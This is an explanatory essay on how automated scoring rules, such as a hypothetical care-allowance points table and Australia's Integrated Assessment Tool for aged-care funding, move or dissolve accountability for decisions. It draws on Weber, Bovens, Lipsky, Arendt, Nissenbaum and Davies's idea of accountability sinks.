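# Automated numerical rules and the loss of accountability for decisions

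## How a number comes to decide, and what accountability requires

A numerical rule turns facts about a case into a number that determines the outcome. Governments use such rules to award benefits, assess taxes and issue fines. Employers use them to sort applicants, and banks use them to grant credit or close accounts. Some rules need no computer, such as the pass mark of an exam. But computers made it easy to apply one rule to millions of people, and in many agencies software now handles everything from the application to the letter of refusal without any official looking at the case. In Australia, the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the level of older people's funded home care since November 2025, and the assessors who enter the answers may not override it.

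A common complaint about these rules is that nobody answers for the result. The clerk points to the system, the manager points to the policy, and the people who wrote the policy have never heard of the case. Writers disagree about whether the rules take responsibility away from people or only move it to others who are harder to find.

### A benefit paid at 50 points

A hypothetical town pays a weekly allowance for help at home. Applicants get 20 points if they cannot climb stairs, 25 if they cannot wash without help, 10 if they live alone, and 5 for each hospital stay in the past year. The total is their score. The town pays the allowance to applicants who score 50 or more, so 50 is the threshold, the score at which the outcome changes.

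Anna cannot climb stairs or wash by herself, and she lives with a husband who is frailer than she is. Her score is 20 + 25 = 45, and she gets nothing. Her neighbour has the same two difficulties and also lives with a husband, but spent a night in hospital in March. The neighbour scores 50 and gets the full allowance.

An official who visited the house might well pay Anna, because a husband who cannot lift her is no help and may need care himself. To do that, the official would need discretion, which is the power to choose between outcomes based on the particular case. If the system had already produced a refusal, the official would need the power to override it, which means replacing the system's outcome with another. If nobody exercises judgement on the case, the refusal is an automated decision.

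Anna was refused because of choices that people made earlier, without knowing her. They chose to measure whether an applicant lives alone rather than whether anyone at home can help. They set the weights, and if they had given 30 points for washing, Anna would have reached the threshold of 50. They may have set that threshold to fit the budget, with little regard to need. They also chose which data to use. A doctor's report, hospital records and Anna's own answers on a form could give three different scores, particularly if pride led her to understate her difficulties. They decided whether to allow exceptions for cases that the points do not fit, and whether an appeal body may question the points themselves or only check the addition. If it may only check the addition, it will confirm Anna's total of 45, because her 20 and 25 points were added correctly.

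### Written rules and learned ones

The town's rule is a coded policy, which people wrote and programmers turned into software. Other rules are derived from data, as Busuioc (2020) describes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*. Developers give a program training data, a large number of past cases that each pair the facts with an outcome. The program calculates which features go with the outcome and how much weight each should carry, then applies those weights to new cases. If the town did this, it would supply ten thousand old files and the program would set the points. People would still choose the files, the outcome to predict and the threshold, but nobody would have chosen 25 points for washing, and perhaps nobody could explain the number.

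Policies tend to go wrong when they are translated into code. A statute can use a vague word and leave its interpretation to an official, but software needs a definite value, so a programmer has to supply one. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, give the example of payroll-tax software, which is difficult to write because the legal language keeps changing and differs between jurisdictions. People who know the field can help to resolve this difficulty. Coded rules can also become unreadable as software ages. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, looked at the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found the decision rules virtually untraceable. The agencies had added to old software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process.

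Learned models inherit the faults of their training data. Busuioc gives the example of a policing model that wrongly marks a district as high in crime. The police send more patrols there, the patrols make more arrests, and those arrests become new training data that seem to confirm the prediction. The model's complexity or the supplier's commercial secrecy can make this loop hard to spot. Albiston and colleagues add that engineers cannot always predict how such systems will behave, which is a deeper problem than an ambiguous tax code.

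Neither sort of rule can do much for Anna on the day. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, point out that rule-based systems and trained classifiers are both inflexible at the moment of decision. Developers can rewrite or retrain them afterwards, but a frail husband makes no difference to the score if the system has no place for him. (A language model that reads a letter from Anna's doctor is a different matter. The claim is about scoring systems.)

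### What it means to be accountable

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, a specific body such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

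Bovens used the word "consequences" instead of "sanctions," the term others used, because ombudsmen in many countries often get people redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only providing information.

The definition excludes several things that can be mistaken for accountability. Anna's town would be transparent if it put its points table on a website. A forum needs that transparency, but publishing the table doesn't oblige any forum to look at it. Consulting pensioners before setting the weights is participation, and a manager's instructions to the programmers are control. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after officials have acted, although those who expect awkward questions may well act differently beforehand.

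Accountability also differs from moral responsibility and legal liability, and the three can fall on different parties. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends largely on what that person knew and could control, and it exists whether or not anybody asks. Legal liability concerns whether the law requires someone to pay, repair the harm or suffer a penalty. Suppose a careless programmer typed 25 for washing when the council had voted for 30. The programmer is slightly to blame. The town, as a legal body, may owe Anna her arrears. The council leader has to explain the error, though she has never seen the code. Bovens describes this last arrangement as the usual one in politics, where the minister answers for everyone below, and notes that it meets moral objections once punishment is at stake.

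Large organisations made accountability difficult long before they had computers. So many people contribute to a policy, and so many leave before it takes effect, that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens follows earlier writers in calling this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member it can catch, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers the individual approach morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to find out what each person did, which is hard when so many were involved.

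Busuioc applies the definition to algorithms and concludes that the computer itself could not be the actor. The actors are still the firms that supply a system and the public bodies that buy and use it, but they have more to explain. Where software advises an official, a forum needs to know how the software reached its output and what the official then did with it.

### From the official's desk to the designer's

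The case for impersonal rules is older than the computer, and its classic author is the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Bureaucracy*, written early in the twentieth century, describes a modern office that does its business according to "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". He was comparing this office with rule by lords and patrons, who gave or withheld things out of favour, sympathy or gratitude, rather than with a wise and kindly official. He argued that equality before the law requires an administration that leaves out such feelings and, in principle, has a system of debatable reasons behind each of its acts. The fuller text in *Economy and Society* lists written files and a regulated appeal to a higher office among the marks of bureaucracy. Weber's impersonal office therefore already has most of what Bovens asks for, since it keeps records, has reasons for its decisions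 and gives people somewhere to complain.

Weber also saw drawbacks in bureaucracy. Formal equality, he argued, does little for people without property, who want courts and government offices to make up for their poor chances in life. The individual official is a cog in a mechanism that only those at the very top can start or stop. Bureaucracies also hide what they know wherever they can, and Weber called the official secret their specific invention.

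Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, studied the bottom of the hierarchy and found much less impersonality than Weber's account suggests. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the title phrase for the agencies where police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges deal with citizens face to face. These workers have wide discretion, and their decisions together make up the policy that citizens actually get. Detailed rules did not prevent this in most welfare departments, where the regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could not have followed them all. Lipsky thought discretion would last because many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and because society wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. He acknowledged that heavy caseloads push workers into shortcuts, and at worst into favouritism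 and stereotyping, but wrote that we are "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

This was already happening in the Netherlands. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the Dutch system of student grants through three stages. At first officials knew many of the students and decided case by case. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s officials began using computers to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it.

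A 1986 law completed this "screen-level" stage. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear. Bovens and Zouridis called the resulting organisation a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain the software and handle complaints.

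Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. In one of their examples, the designers of the student-grant software had based its travel-expenses rule on a particular reading of the law, which an administrative court rejected. It is encouraging that a court reviewed the designers' choice, but worrying that a coded misreading applies to every student it covers until someone challenges it in court.

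They also saw gains, since software is not influenced by things an official might notice through the window, such as who came by car. They cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors in that research arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much. As remedies, they proposed parliamentary review of the software, hardship clauses for cases the rules do not fit, and publication of the decision trees.

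Automation has since grown. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submit each year. They also report findings that complicate the idea that discretion simply moved from officials to system designers. Inspectors with new software found ways to keep some of it, and one Dutch study concluded that discretion had been hidden rather than moved. Formally, ministers and senior managers still have to approve every new application.

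Pääkkönen and colleagues explain this with the French sociologist Michel Crozier's idea that rigid rules shift power towards whoever controls the remaining uncertainty. In a French state monopoly that Crozier studied, maintenance workers had this power because only they could repair the machines and no rule could specify in advance how they did it. In Anna's town, it might belong to the person who decides what "cannot wash without help" means.

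### The sentence from 1979

People often share online a typed page stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". It is usually attributed to an internal IBM training session in 1979, but the evidence for that is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first appeared in a February 2017 tweet, which gave the date and the source. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the collection several times without finding it. The page may well be genuine, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

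The sentence's conclusion does not follow from its premise alone. The premise is right on Bovens's definition, because a computer owes no one a justification and has nothing to lose if a court condemns it. But the conclusion also assumes that when a computer decides, nobody else can be made to answer for the decision. Anna's town has a council, a benefits office, a software supplier and a programmer. Four views differ on whether any of them would have to explain her 45 points to a body that could do something about it.

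Some argue that numerical rules remove responsibility and turn an organisation into what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, where the people affected by a decision cannot reach anyone able to change it. Others argue that a written rule is easier to hold to account than a person, because outsiders can inspect, test and correct a rule but not an official's private motives. A third group holds that somebody is always responsible. They deny that there is any "responsibility gap", meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because none could foresee or control what the machine did. Still others would settle responsibility in advance by requiring that a person make the final decision, with the power to override the score.

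## An Australian case in which assessors may not overrule the score

The dispute over Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) involves nearly every point on which these views differ. A trained assessor interviews an older person and fills in a long questionnaire, and software then sets how much government money the person gets for help at home. Neither the assessor nor the delegate, who holds the legal power to make the decision and signs it, may change the result, even if they think it is wrong.

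The programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 together with a new Aged Care Act. It has eight funding levels for people who need ongoing help. Some applicants go instead to the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, an older scheme for people with lighter needs, and some qualify for neither. Two algorithms use the answers to the questionnaire, the IAT. One sets the funding level, and the other sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

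### From an interview to one of eight levels

The government wanted assessments to be more consistent. Several sets of organisations used to carry them out, and according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*, results varied and people often had to change organisations as their needs changed. A royal commission on aged care recommended a single assessment process in February 2021, and the department developed the IAT in response. Outside organisations still employ the assessors, under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment.

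Emails and briefing papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the funding algorithm works. The assessor records answers in the IAT and, if the person's condition calls for it, uses one or more of 11 clinical instruments, such as a memory test or a scale for incontinence. The algorithm then works through three layers in order: what the person can do unaided (functional ability), how far the help they already have meets their needs, and "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of others with the same abilities and help.

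This design is better than the points table in Anna's town because the second layer should in principle account for the fact that her husband cannot lift her.

The third layer consists of regression equations, formulas whose weights statisticians calculate from past cases. So the IAT is partly a coded policy and partly a rule derived from data. The Aged Care Rules, the regulations under the new Act, set out the first two layers. An official confirmed in an October 2025 email that the Rules do not contain the regression equations, and added that the department had taken the same approach with its funding system for nursing homes. Someone with only the Rules could therefore follow most of the calculation but could not check the last step.

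Even good weights describe averages, and an assessor in the living room will sometimes see a need that no question covers.

The weights have also been questioned. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* says that experts estimated how much support a person would need based on answers to an assessment, and that experts disagree even when they use well-developed instruments. The article adds that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. That seems too strong as a general rule, since independent errors can partly cancel in a total and many people never take most of the tests. The article's complaint that there were no studies of how well these combined assessments predict which services people go on to use, or how they fare, is harder to answer.

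### What the 2023 trial could show

Critics and the government disagree about whether anyone tested the algorithm. According to the Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, it emerged in the Senate that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". The department points to a live trial that began in April 2023, ran for three months and produced 22,002 assessments. Both can be right, because the trial was mainly meant to collect data for refining the classification system and could not test an algorithm that the department had not yet finished.

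The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, and released that review along with the emails. The consultants judged whether the data were fit for building a classification system, but did not examine the modelling. They found that fewer than 3% of participants (under 660 people) completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors also skipped the memory and cognition tests so often in the first half of the trial that the department had to write to them about it. Any weight that depends on these instruments is therefore based on far fewer than 22,000 cases.

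Taylor Fry's opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments during 2024–25 and would not determine funding directly. The consultants thought it prudent to run any such system for a period with no money at stake. They understood that the department would do substantial testing of the model, and that the results would inform how far final responsibility stayed with a human decision-maker. They wrote that whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person was "out of scope for us to examine". They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

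The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence heard by a Senate inquiry, the decision to end overrides dates from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Assessors completed these after that budget, so they cannot have been the reason for removing the human decision-maker. Whoever made the decision had the trial data and a review whose writers had said they were not addressing the question.

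### The instruction to accept the outcome

Assessment organisations got the new instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before the change. Officials had prepared talking points for calls to every organisation, along with an updated assessment manual. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explained that an assessor who plans to recommend ongoing home support must accept the outcome that the IAT generates, such as level 5. The officials cited section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which they read as allowing no other ongoing level to be recommended or approved.

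The software still has an override function, which assessors may use to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. Assessors must enter a reason each time they use it. The department said it would regularly monitor use of the override and raise any misuse with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted. Even so, an assessor who uses the override for a client's sake now creates a problem for their employer, which depends on the department for its contract.

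The department described all this as a clarification, but its own officials expected blunter questions. One, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the correct outcome. The prepared answer was that the algorithm rested on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors used their clinical judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the department would keep reviewing the algorithm. Another question was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate instruments. A third was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The officials answered by describing the three layers, and their description mentions no hardship clause of the kind that Bovens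 and Zouridis recommended for such systems. The terms of reference for a wider inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, *Support at Home Program*, include both hardship assistance and the effects on First Nations communities.

Some people who had worked on the tool were surprised. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, assessors had earlier heard that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, said the system the government introduced was a fundamental betrayal of what the group had meant to build.

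### Who answers when the result looks wrong

The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes one person's case. The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength, and physiotherapy keeps the partner walking. Under the old system the partner had level 3 of 4. After a reassessment the algorithm gave level 3 of 8, which the petitioner describes as a fraction of the earlier support, and the couple cannot pay for the physiotherapy themselves. This is one side's account, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the algorithm erred or the old level was too generous. But suppose the new level is wrong and the couple want someone to explain it.

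The assessor is the only person in the system whom the people being assessed have met. An assessor can be at fault, for example by recording that someone walks safely when they do not. But if the answers are accurate, the assessor has nothing to justify, because they did not choose the weights and had no power over the result. The independent senator David Pocock asked department officials what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's summary, the officials replied that assessors were there to run it.

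Section 78 of the Act formally lets delegates decide a person's level, but they must do so by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. A delegate asked for reasons could truthfully reply that the law allowed no other result. Even the Dutch student-grant officials of the early 1980s could reject what the computer proposed.

The department built the algorithm, and its prepared answer for anyone who disagreed with an outcome was that the algorithm follows a set of rules and uses "responses the assessor inputs". That is accurate, but it sends the couple back to the assessor and the Rules. The Rules are a legal text of the kind ministers make, so the only person left to ask about them is the Minister for Aged Care and Seniors, Sam Rae.

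*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". The name alludes to Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to raise debts against welfare recipients. Rae said the algorithm does not replace assessors, which workers disputed in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). He is right that assessors still do the interviews and fill in the answers, but they can no longer decide the level, which is what Ryan had asked about. The petition states that officials warned Rae three days before the rollout that assessors would have no power to override the score, in which case he knew about the restriction before it took effect.

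Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, a commentary, concludes that responsibility is diffused and that it becomes hard to say who decided that a particular person should get less. That is true of individual cases, but the general decision is easier to trace, because the government removed the override before a known budget and a named minister defends the result in Parliament. No one has power over the couple's own case. The assessor and the delegate know the case but cannot change the level, and the minister can change the Rules only for everybody at once.

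### Complaints and reviews

A person who thinks the level is wrong has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to review it. If there was an error in the assessment, the delegate can also request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, by the opposition MP David Batt, cites officials' evidence to the Senate that there were 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year. That is about fourteen times as many per month. Healthed gives a figure of some 800 people by late March 2026, which fits if more requests arrived at the end of the period or if some people made two. A new programme would have brought more requests in any case, and the publicity probably encouraged others. If assessors kept up the pace of 2024–25, they completed more than 80,000 assessments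 in those five months, and little more than 1% led to a request. The other 99% were not necessarily right, since people who are ill, or who have never heard of the 28 days, may not ask.

The Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. In the remaining 224, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59%. People with the strongest grievances are the most likely to persist, so this figure is a poor measure of how often the IAT errs in general. It does show that the first decision was often not the right one in the cases that reviewers considered fully.

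It is less clear what the reviewers were correcting. If the Rules bind reviewers as strictly as they bind delegates, a reviewer can presumably replace a wrong answer in the questionnaire and rerun the calculation, but cannot decide that a correct calculation gave the wrong level. The person with a brain tumour would then be in the same position as Anna, whose appeal body may only check the addition.

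Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has also collected more than 150 examples of what it considers incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn their money from these packages and would gain from higher levels, though that doesn't make the examples wrong. No one has published the most important figure, which is how often the algorithm and a panel of qualified assessors would disagree about the same people, and which would be right.

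### The government's defence

The government's case is stronger than the slogan "robo aged care" suggests. Funding for aged care is limited, and the department describes standardisation as a way to share it consistently and fairly. Its officials promised that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding. A sympathetic assessor who raises one client's level spends money that could have shortened the wait of another person, who isn't there to object. Assessors also work for many separate organisations. If they could override the result, a person's level might again depend on which organisation assessed them, which is the problem the reform was meant to fix.

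Rae has also said, according to Healthed, that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. If the figure is sound, human judgement was producing errors on a very large scale, and critics need to explain why it would do better now. But a figure about the old system doesn't show that the IAT allocates money more accurately, and it isn't a reason to prevent people from correcting the IAT's clear mistakes. A government could keep the algorithm as the normal method and still let a small number of senior clinicians overrule it with written reasons, which an auditor could check for favouritism or drift.

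Consistency is a limited defence, because an algorithm can consistently underrate a certain illness. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) makes a complaint of this kind on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body. Their needs can grow quickly, so a level that was right at the interview may soon be too low.

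### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the IAT in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. MND Australia, however, warned that an inquiry into complaints could miss the main issue unless it examined the algorithm itself.

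The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

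The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier an official had assured colleagues that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. They seem to have meant different things, because regression equations, unlike some learned models, are simple enough for any statistician to check, but only if the statistician has them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to reproduce people's results from it.

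When the department cited its 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25, he replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received wrong ones. MND Australia's warning was fair. The report is good evidence that the department gave people too little explanation and no adequate remedy. It does not show whether the algorithm sets funding levels better or worse than assessors would.

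By then the Senate had already passed a bill to bring the override back. The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored the bill together, and it passed on 2 July 2026 (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). According to the Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, every group except the governing Labor Party supported it. The bill also needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it there. The Ombudsman's report in October still described a law under which assessors had no power to replace the result.

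The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn an outcome that underestimated a person's needs or priority but, as Aged Care Insite describes it, not one that overestimated them. This protects frail people from an assessor who might cut their care. It also means that every override would cost money, which would matter to a government with a fixed budget. The Ombudsman instead recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision where an outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases.

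An Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so the department was free to take no further action. But it has had to explain itself to him and to the Senate, and the government has made some concessions. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after assessors lost the power to change a level. It has also commissioned an independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

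## The view that numerical rules dissolve responsibility

Decades before Australian assessors lost the power to overrule a score, the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as a form of government in its own right. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) added it to the old list of monarchy (rule by one), oligarchy (rule by a few) and democracy (rule by many). She called it "rule by Nobody" because its system of offices is so intricate that no one in it is responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny, because no one is left to ask for an account.

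In a passage that The New York Review of Books reprinted in 2013, she wrote that people under a full bureaucracy have nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on. She thought this made violence more attractive, and used it to explain the student revolts of the 1960s. Adam Clair's essay *Rule by Nobody*, in the magazine Real Life, applies her description to algorithms, which nobody can shame or persuade. Anna, whose 45 points fell short of the town's threshold, could have embarrassed a clerk who made the same decision.

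But Arendt limited this idea in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that discusses the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. She again called bureaucracy the rule of nobody, but said that such definitions are of no use in a courtroom. If a defendant pleads that he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one and why he stayed. To shift the blame, he has to name other people, who may then become defendants too. The system may lessen his guilt, but it does not excuse him.

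So rule by Nobody can end once a court questions a named person. But most people who miss a threshold never get such a hearing. Anna was not the victim of a crime, and her appeal body may only check the addition. The view that rules dissolve responsibility is most convincing where no forum can ask who chose the rule and why.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were getting used to computer-related harms for which nobody took responsibility. In the account she used, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. She described four barriers to accountability that hide one of these conditions or let people escape the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders the barriers for machine learning.

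One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Programmers had reused code from an older model, engineers had left out the mechanical locks that kept the older model safe, and hospital staff had learned to carry on past obscure error messages. Machine learning involves even more people. One team defines the task and gathers the data, another picks a type of model and trains it many times, and a third monitors how it behaves in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that many people at another company helped build. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

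Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard. Nissenbaum used the term for errors of modelling and design as well as coding. Martin Sustrik, a former Google engineer, gives an example in his post *Accountability Sinks*. A credit company printed customers' names on its cards, which had room for 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided against redesigning the card and chose to reject those applicants, who never learned why.

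With learned models the excuse is more plausible, because some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, it will be wrong about roughly 600 of them, and the developers can truthfully tell each of the 600 that it performed as promised. Doctors make mistakes too, but people still decided that 94% was good enough and accepted a particular mix of missed tumours and false alarms. If 6% of the patients have a tumour, a program that declares everyone healthy, and so misses every tumour, is also 94% accurate. If accuracy later drops, the developers can call that a bug, even if they carelessly trained the program on patients unlike the clinic's.

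People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intent. In 2016, Northpointe, a company whose software scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, was criticized for producing biased scores. According to Cooper and colleagues, it blamed the incompatibility of different mathematical definitions of fairness. An imperfect score generally cannot satisfy every definition at once if two groups reoffend at different rates, but people still choose which definition it should satisfy.

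The last barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Suppliers of learned models also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. Makers of physical machines can blame the user instead, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

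These barriers are serious, but they come largely from the way companies build and sell software and from what the law lets them disclaim. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists traced discrimination by learned models to biased data and worked on training methods to correct it, when they could have dismissed it as one more bug. Legislators could also impose strict liability, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault, so a victim wouldn't need to work out which of the many people involved was to blame. Strict liability would compensate Anna if the town had harmed her in a way the law recognises, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to explain why washing is worth 25 points.

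### How an accountability sink works

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly concern what happens after something has gone wrong. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies describes accountability sinks, which let people evade accountability in the same way every day, even when the software works correctly or there is no software. One of his examples is an airline gate.

Suppose an airline has a policy that when a flight is oversold, the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer points lose their seats. A gate attendant applies this policy to a woman on her way to a funeral. The attendant can see that the result is cruel but has no power to change it. The woman asks to speak to someone who can, but the attendant says that is against company policy. The executive who wrote the policy therefore never hears about the funeral and has no reason to think the policy needs an exception.

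An accountability sink must break the link between the passenger and the executive. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, Davies writes that a sink has to stop the reactions of the person affected from influencing how the system operates. A strict rule with a working complaints line is therefore not a sink. A sink also doesn't require bad intent, since the executive may be a kind person who would have changed the policy at once if the complaint had reached them.

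Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this principle, the attendant is accountable for almost nothing and the executive for nearly everything. The person who can change the policy is still responsible, but because of the sink they never have to exercise that responsibility. It is worse when nobody may set a rule aside for an individual, as with the IAT. People are still accountable for the rule, but by Davies's principle no one is accountable for its effect on a particular person.

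Taken literally, the principle excuses people it shouldn't. A programmer who carelessly typed the wrong number of points and then left his job with the town can no longer change anything, but the council could still fairly call him back to explain. "Able to change" therefore has to include what someone could have changed at the time.

In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing landed at Schiphol Airport, near Amsterdam, with 440 ground squirrels and without the required import papers. Staff could not send the animals on to the buyer in Athens or return them. They put all 440 into an industrial shredder, on the orders of the Dutch agriculture department. In Davies's account, which Sustrik quotes, the rule-makers had presumably expected the threat of destruction to make people careful with their paperwork, so that it would rarely be carried out. The only safeguard left was that workers in a shed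 might disobey the government. Davies thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then refuse the hundredth time.

The publisher's summary of the book describes sinks as making it impossible to identify the source of mistakes. The squirrel case does not support so strong a claim, because it did come out who had given the order, and KLM's board expressed regret. But by then the squirrels were dead. A sink can cause harm without hiding anyone permanently, if nobody can reach the right person in time.

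A numerical target can also have this effect, even when it does not decide individual cases. A Working Library recounts Davies's example of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about the voting-machine company Dominion. Apparently no one at Fox made an explicit decision to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience figures up, and the stories followed from that. In 2023 Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit, so the lack of an explicit decision did not protect the company. However, Dominion had the money and the lawyers to pursue a broadcaster for two years, and few people who are refused a benefit have such resources.

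### Why officials want numbers

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, offers an explanation of why officials accept such arrangements, and often ask for them. It argues that officials turn to strict calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement and they are too weak to insist on it, not because they are powerful or admire science. A formula lets an official tell an angry senator that the decision followed from the calculation. One of Porter's main cases is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps developed increasingly uniform ways of calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, an elite with a secure position, also calculated a great deal but left more to their own discretion.

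Companies may do the same. A commenter on Sustrik's post cites an essay by Ivan Vendrov, who asked why technology firms pursue crude measures of how much people use a product, even when this is bad for business. He blamed mistrust and cowardice, arguing that managers prefer measures that a deceptive colleague cannot easily manipulate, while better measures require them to trust somebody's judgement.

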